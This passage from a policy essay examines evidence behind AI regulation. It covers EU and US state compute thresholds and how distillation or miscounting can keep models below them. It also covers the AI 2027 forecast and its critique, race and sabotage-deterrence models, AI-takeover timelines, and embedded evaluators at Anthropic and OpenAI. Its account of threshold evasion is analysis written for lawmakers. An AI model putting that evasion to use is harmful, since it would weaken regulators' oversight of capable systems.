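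*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that every one attaches duties to training compute and none to inference, the compute a model uses when it answers questions. A model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer from a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute and may be much better, but the training compute has not changed.

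The philosopher Toby Ord explored the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If companies spend the extra compute on serving customers, a model's strongest abilities may be available only to people who can pay to run it at length. If they spend it on producing training data for the next model, capabilities could grow quickly inside a company before outsiders notice. The EU rules would count much of the compute in the second case, because the Commission includes compute used to generate private training data, but they would count none of it in the first.

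Judging what a model can do after hours of reasoning is therefore outside the scope of a training-compute threshold. The threshold may still work as a first filter, since run-time reasoning requires a trained model. *Beyond Training* keeps it for that purpose, but not to govern what happens after training.

### Miscounting and staying below the line

A developer can also get the number wrong. The Commission's formula applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token:

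- with 37 billion: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- with 671 billion: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is correct because the law counts operations. The second would be a calculation error large enough to put the model far over the EU threshold. Smaller errors matter only when a model is near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 10.4 × 10^24 and crossed the threshold.

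Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction it covers has an independent technical way to check them. Heim and Koessler are right that chip providers could confirm a developer's figure, but a regulator still has to ask them.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates an opening for feedback errors. Suppose a company has a 400-billion-parameter model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It now trains a smaller one, with 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens, and has the large model write two trillion of them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total is:

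- training: 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- writing the private data: 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- total: 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute used to train a large model does not count toward a smaller model distilled from it, so the smaller one stays below the EU threshold even if it has much of the larger one's ability. This weakens the argument that evading the threshold always produces a weaker model. Lawmakers could close this gap by covering distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

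Developers distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, so a model just below the compute threshold is not proof of evasion. The largest companies will cross the threshold anyway with their best models. Mid-sized firms probably have the strongest incentive to stay below it, because they could then avoid the systemic-risk duties altogether.

### Europe's power to move its line

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *Article 51* requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Act sets no date for deciding whether a change is necessary. By contrast, the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year.

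Pressure to change the threshold began well before enforcement. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that a package of amendments did not raise it, Euronews (2025) reported. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold as a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had still not committed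 to updating it. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25.

Critics found the problem before enforcement began, and the Commission had not yet acted on it. Its hesitation is easier to defend than the Basel Committee's over VaR, because the critics mostly wanted the rules to cover fewer models, while the evidence on algorithms suggests they should cover more.

The Commission can also correct individual cases. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, although its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safety measures to make this case, because the Commission treats them as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools. This power could catch a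 dangerous distilled model if someone tests it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

The Act also phases in its duties for developers. They began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The first year worked somewhat like a parallel run. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes how its AI Office received information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them. But the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover took effect on a fixed date, and the law did not require the Commission to reconsider the threshold first, whatever the Office had learned about it.

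### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring a decision on its threshold. The state's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 compute threshold. But the department can only make recommendations, the legislature need not respond, and no official can change the threshold. The EU has an official who can change its threshold, but it has set no date for a review.

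SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold, so its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Better algorithms do not make this threshold obsolete, but it means that a small company with a very capable model faces lighter rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. None of these duties requires anyone to decide whether the compute threshold is set at the right level.

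The incident reports and audits will not reveal a threshold that is too high either, because they come only from developers the laws already cover. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP causes serious harm, its developer may have no duty to report it under any of these laws. To validate the threshold, a regulator would have to test models on both sides of it. Each year, the EU's AI Office could evaluate ten models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could promise in advance to publish a decision on the threshold if two or more proved as dangerous as models above it.

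## Forecasts, race models and safety evidence in AI policy proposals

A regulator can test a compute threshold on models that already exist. Other AI proposals depend on forecasts of systems nobody has built, on game theory about how rivals would behave, or on safety tests that only the developer can run. All three are hard to check before a government decides, though outsiders have examined one of the forecasts more closely than they have most government models.

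### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over its own development and far exceeds human abilities by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a year earlier, led the small group behind it, the AI Futures Project. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. In May the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, but the scenario does not seem to have changed his government's policy. Vance doubted that America could pause if China did not, and the White House titled its July AI plan *Winning the Race*.

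A simulation supported the story's dates by forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the simulation's two methods extended a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published in March 2025. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, then worked out how long a task an AI could complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, this "time horizon" was about 15 minutes for the best model of early 2025.

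The forecasters assumed that the horizon would next double in 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for all the doublings that will ever happen is:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 × T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

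| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 27 months | 21 months |
| 256 hours (six weeks of work) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16,384 hours (eight years of work) | 72 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months even if AI could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks today. It would reach a ten-year horizon, Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, only eight months later than if it had started from 15 minutes.

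The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, for which the forecasters gave little justification. The horizon would become infinite in late 2032 if the reduction were 5%, and in autumn 2027 if it were 15%. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10% figure.

### What the critique found

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model and its code. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points and found that both fit about equally well. But one curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

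titotal also found several errors of other kinds:

- The code exaggerated how much AI already helped AI research. Run backwards, it implied that progress was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%.
- The second method appeared to rest on a curve fitted to a benchmark of research tasks. The simulation ignored the fitted curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
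- The group had publicised a graph of its prediction that did not come from the model.
- One argument for the accelerating curve pointed the wrong way. Companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, which makes recent progress look faster than it was.

The first is a calculation error, and the AI Futures Project says fixing it made the median date about nine months later. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections, along with a few small improvements by the group, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

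The group still defends the accelerating curve. METR measures the horizon against human workers, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that nobody had meant to run the model from 15 nanoseconds, and that a forecast of runaway progress may reasonably break down once that progress begins. These are good answers to the charge that an infinite horizon is absurd, but they don't help predict when an AI would reach one, which is what readers wanted to know.

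Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such forecasts need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that the episode was itself peer review, and had worked better than a journal would have. He is right about speed and depth. The group had published its code and offered money for corrections, and titotal, a stranger to the group, found the main errors in two months, far sooner than anyone found those in the debt study. But by then, in June, the vice-president had already read the scenario. Titotal had also at first meant to ignore the forecast, and looked into it only because millions of people were seeing it. A forecast sent privately to six officials will not attract the same scrutiny.

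### Whether a flawed forecast is better than none

titotal's main conclusion was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project answers that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. A student who starts law school without thinking about AI is betting that it will not transform the profession soon. Armies play out an invasion of Taiwan without being able to predict one, and the group thinks that writing down a rough model is better than using intuition alone.

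The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests. titotal recommends plans that would hold up whatever happens with AI. The group agrees, and adds that such plans must also work if AI advances very quickly. For a government, the consequences of a wrong forecast therefore matter more than the median date. If superhuman coders don't arrive until 2035, requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would have been a small burden, while banning large training runs would have been a heavy one. A minister who proposed such a ban on the strength of this model would need to know that a different guess at one parameter moves the date by five years.

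The model was much weaker as evidence for 2027 in particular. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's pace had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication the authors' medians were later, and 2027 was only their most likely year. They added a note saying so to the website in November 2025, seven months after publication.

### The successor model and the newest forecasts

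The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new model's milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human programmers to do so. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In August the group added a method that relies less on the disputed curve. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the gain over working without AI keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the present speed at twice normal, the doubling time at five months and the speed needed for an automated coder at 20 times normal:

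doublings needed = log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.2

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or spring 2028

Anyone can redo this calculation with other numbers, which is an improvement. Two other methods gave nearly the same date, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. It was a weak reason because he had chosen the inputs to all three methods, so their errors may be as closely related as those of the British pandemic models that shared one doubling time.

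Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. METR had spent the autumn inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

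Others draw weaker conclusions from the same evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas the forecast also needs a step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that is superhuman at almost everything. That step may require data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect and which METR's findings do not cover. He also suspects that greater computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before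 2029 above 50% and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. For most laws the gap between 20% and 50% matters little, since a government would prepare for either.

### Good forecasts from bad models

The 2025 model should be judged on the evidence that supported its inputs in April 2025, and there was very little. Its median of August 2027, which contained the errors, is now closer to its authors' expectations than the corrected median of November 2029. This does not show that the model was right, because the errors had nothing to do with Anthropic's progress in 2026. A model can produce an accurate date because two mistakes cancel, but in the next forecast the mistakes may add up.

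The scenario deserves more credit, because it contained dated predictions that people could score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. They were grading their own predictions, but these had been public for a year, and anyone could dispute a grade. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI's contribution to its own progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasts had moved later and then earlier within 18 months, so a law with dates based on any one of them would soon have looked badly timed.

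The successor model has now failed a real test, which the original never faced. One surprise does not refute it, because an event with a probability of 4% should still happen once in 25 times. The surprise also depends on METR's estimate of 2, which is uncertain. METR would not have been astonished by 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the main benchmark gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

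### Does knowing your rival make a race safer?

Vance's worry about China is an argument from game theory, and the best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The paper models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

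The remaining parameter is enmity. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. If its enmity is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose first that neither knows any capability, even its own. Each then balances a safer victory against a lower chance of winning, and chooses:

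safety = 1 ÷ (2 × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

Now suppose both capabilities are public. The weaker team can still win by cutting its own safety, and will do so if the leader is too careful. The highest safety the leader can afford is:

safety = capability gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Averaging over all possible gaps gives the chance of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows both |
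|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

In the model, more information makes the race more dangerous. Two teams that know they are nearly level each cut safety almost to nothing, and small gaps are more common than large ones when capabilities are random. Taken literally, the result implies that governments should keep their AI progress secret. Both columns also show that lower enmity reduces the danger.

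Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later changed one premise of the older model, in which the team with the slightest lead is certain to win. In their model, a lead only raises the chance of winning, by an amount they call the decisiveness of the race. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that rivals take more risks when they learn they are close and fewer when they learn they are far apart.

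The older formula already produces both effects. With enmity at 1, teams with no information choose a safety level of 0.5. A leader that learns the gap is 0.8 raises its safety level to 0.8, and one that learns it is 0.1 lowers its level to 0.1. Whether a government should want its rivals to know its position therefore depends on how close the race is and how decisive a small lead would be.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in effect ran a robustness check, and the policy advice did not hold up. Even if the algebra in both models is correct, it doesn't settle anything about the United States and China, because nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness, and real governments are not single players who choose one number. The models are useful for showing which facts a proposal depends on, but a minister who cites either as proof that secrecy or openness is safer is using it beyond its scope.

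### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI capable of dominating the world. A threatened state would first spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build such an AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it was already in place. They wanted governments to stabilise it, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

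The argument needs five premises:

1. A state can detect a rival's dangerous project in time.
2. It can stop the project, or delay it for long enough.
3. It would rather attack, and risk retaliation, than let the project finish.
4. The rival believes this.
5. Both sides know roughly which projects would trigger an attack, so a state that stays below the line is safe.

The comparison with nuclear weapons hides how demanding the first two are. Suppose a government values success at 100, and a failed attempt costs it 20 in wasted money and equipment. It will hold back only if:

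chance of being stopped > 100 ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 83%

If detection and sabotage are equally reliable and independent, each must work at least 91% of the time. Under nuclear deterrence, the punishment is the destruction of the country. If that loss is 1,000 instead of 20, a 9% chance of it is enough to deter. Sabotage has to be nearly certain because it takes away the prize but adds little punishment.

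Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, disputed the first premise. He argued that states would have to watch chips, buildings and staff, and could miss an advance in algorithms that needs few of them. They could also attack a harmless project after mistaking it for a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect surveillance, and that AI companies are easy to spy on. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI, concentrated on the fifth premise. He argued that if the trigger is AI improving itself without human help, a rival may see it too late, so states would need an earlier and clearer trigger. Three researchers at RAND, a policy institute, doubted that strikes could reliably stop a dispersed project and warned that strikes could start a war.

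Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer a rough test of the second premise, and the results are discouraging. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. Sabotage may delay a programme, which could be valuable if governments use the time to negotiate, so there is a reason to have the option available. But that gives little reason to assume that the threat alone will stop anyone.

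The newest forecasts make the first premise less likely to hold. If AI produces most of the progress inside a company, a foreign intelligence service has less time to act after it notices the acceleration. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate the acceleration at one company, even with that company's cooperation.

### Safety results nobody else can rerun

AI laws in California and New York rely on developers to describe their own risks. A developer might report that its model solved 40% of a set of tasks relevant to biological weapons, below the 50% the company treats as dangerous. Outsiders usually cannot rerun the test, because the company keeps the tasks secret and may have tested a version of the model it never released. Keeping the tasks secret is reasonable, since publishing them could help an attacker and let future models learn the answers.

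Better reporting can still help readers judge a result. If they know the test had 50 tasks, they can work out that a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the model may be above the threshold. In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM for tests of chemical and biological risk. It asks developers to state, among other things, how many tasks they used, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how human experts did. Readers still couldn't reproduce the result from this information, so a mistake in the developer's scoring program could go unnoticed even if the report were complete.

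In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Legislators could use a similar list to compare competing proposals and quickly spot any that set no threshold or name nobody to enforce it. But the score measures what a document contains, so if regulators rewarded high scores, companies would have a reason to write better documents and change nothing else. This is the same feedback error that VaR limits produced at banks.

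### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have given some outsiders access to the evidence, which neither forms nor scores provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, describes giving six METR staff employee-like access and compares them to resident bank examiners. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

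The first results show why access matters. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a conclusion no outside reader could have reached from the public report.

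METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. This is a much better arrangement than that of the credit rating agencies, whose income came from the banks they rated.

Publication went less well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic was entitled to redact anything not already public. The assessment had begun two months before Anthropic announced its terms, but the redactions were still broad. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings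 depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Ofqual's proposed agreement with the Royal Statistical Society was worse, since the society feared it would silence the experts for years.

Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings and that its researchers were unsure how to weigh it, which makes a second opinion especially useful. The estimate is already being used elsewhere. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the range and described development as moving "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and Lifland and colleagues name the estimate as the biggest single reason for their new forecast.

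OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter as much as redaction. If an evaluator finds a serious fault three weeks before a legislature votes and agrees to wait four weeks, lawmakers won't learn of it until after the vote. The published terms would be safer with a short maximum delay and an exception for findings that bear on a pending decision. The companies also have no general duty to respond to the evaluators' findings, so these agreements mainly improve access, one of the four premises of adversarial review.

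A government could appoint a second team to read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing the evidence itself. This is how the journals handle confidential data. The independent audits that Illinois will require could do part of this job if the auditors see the same material. The audits begin in 2028, a year after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the human researchers.
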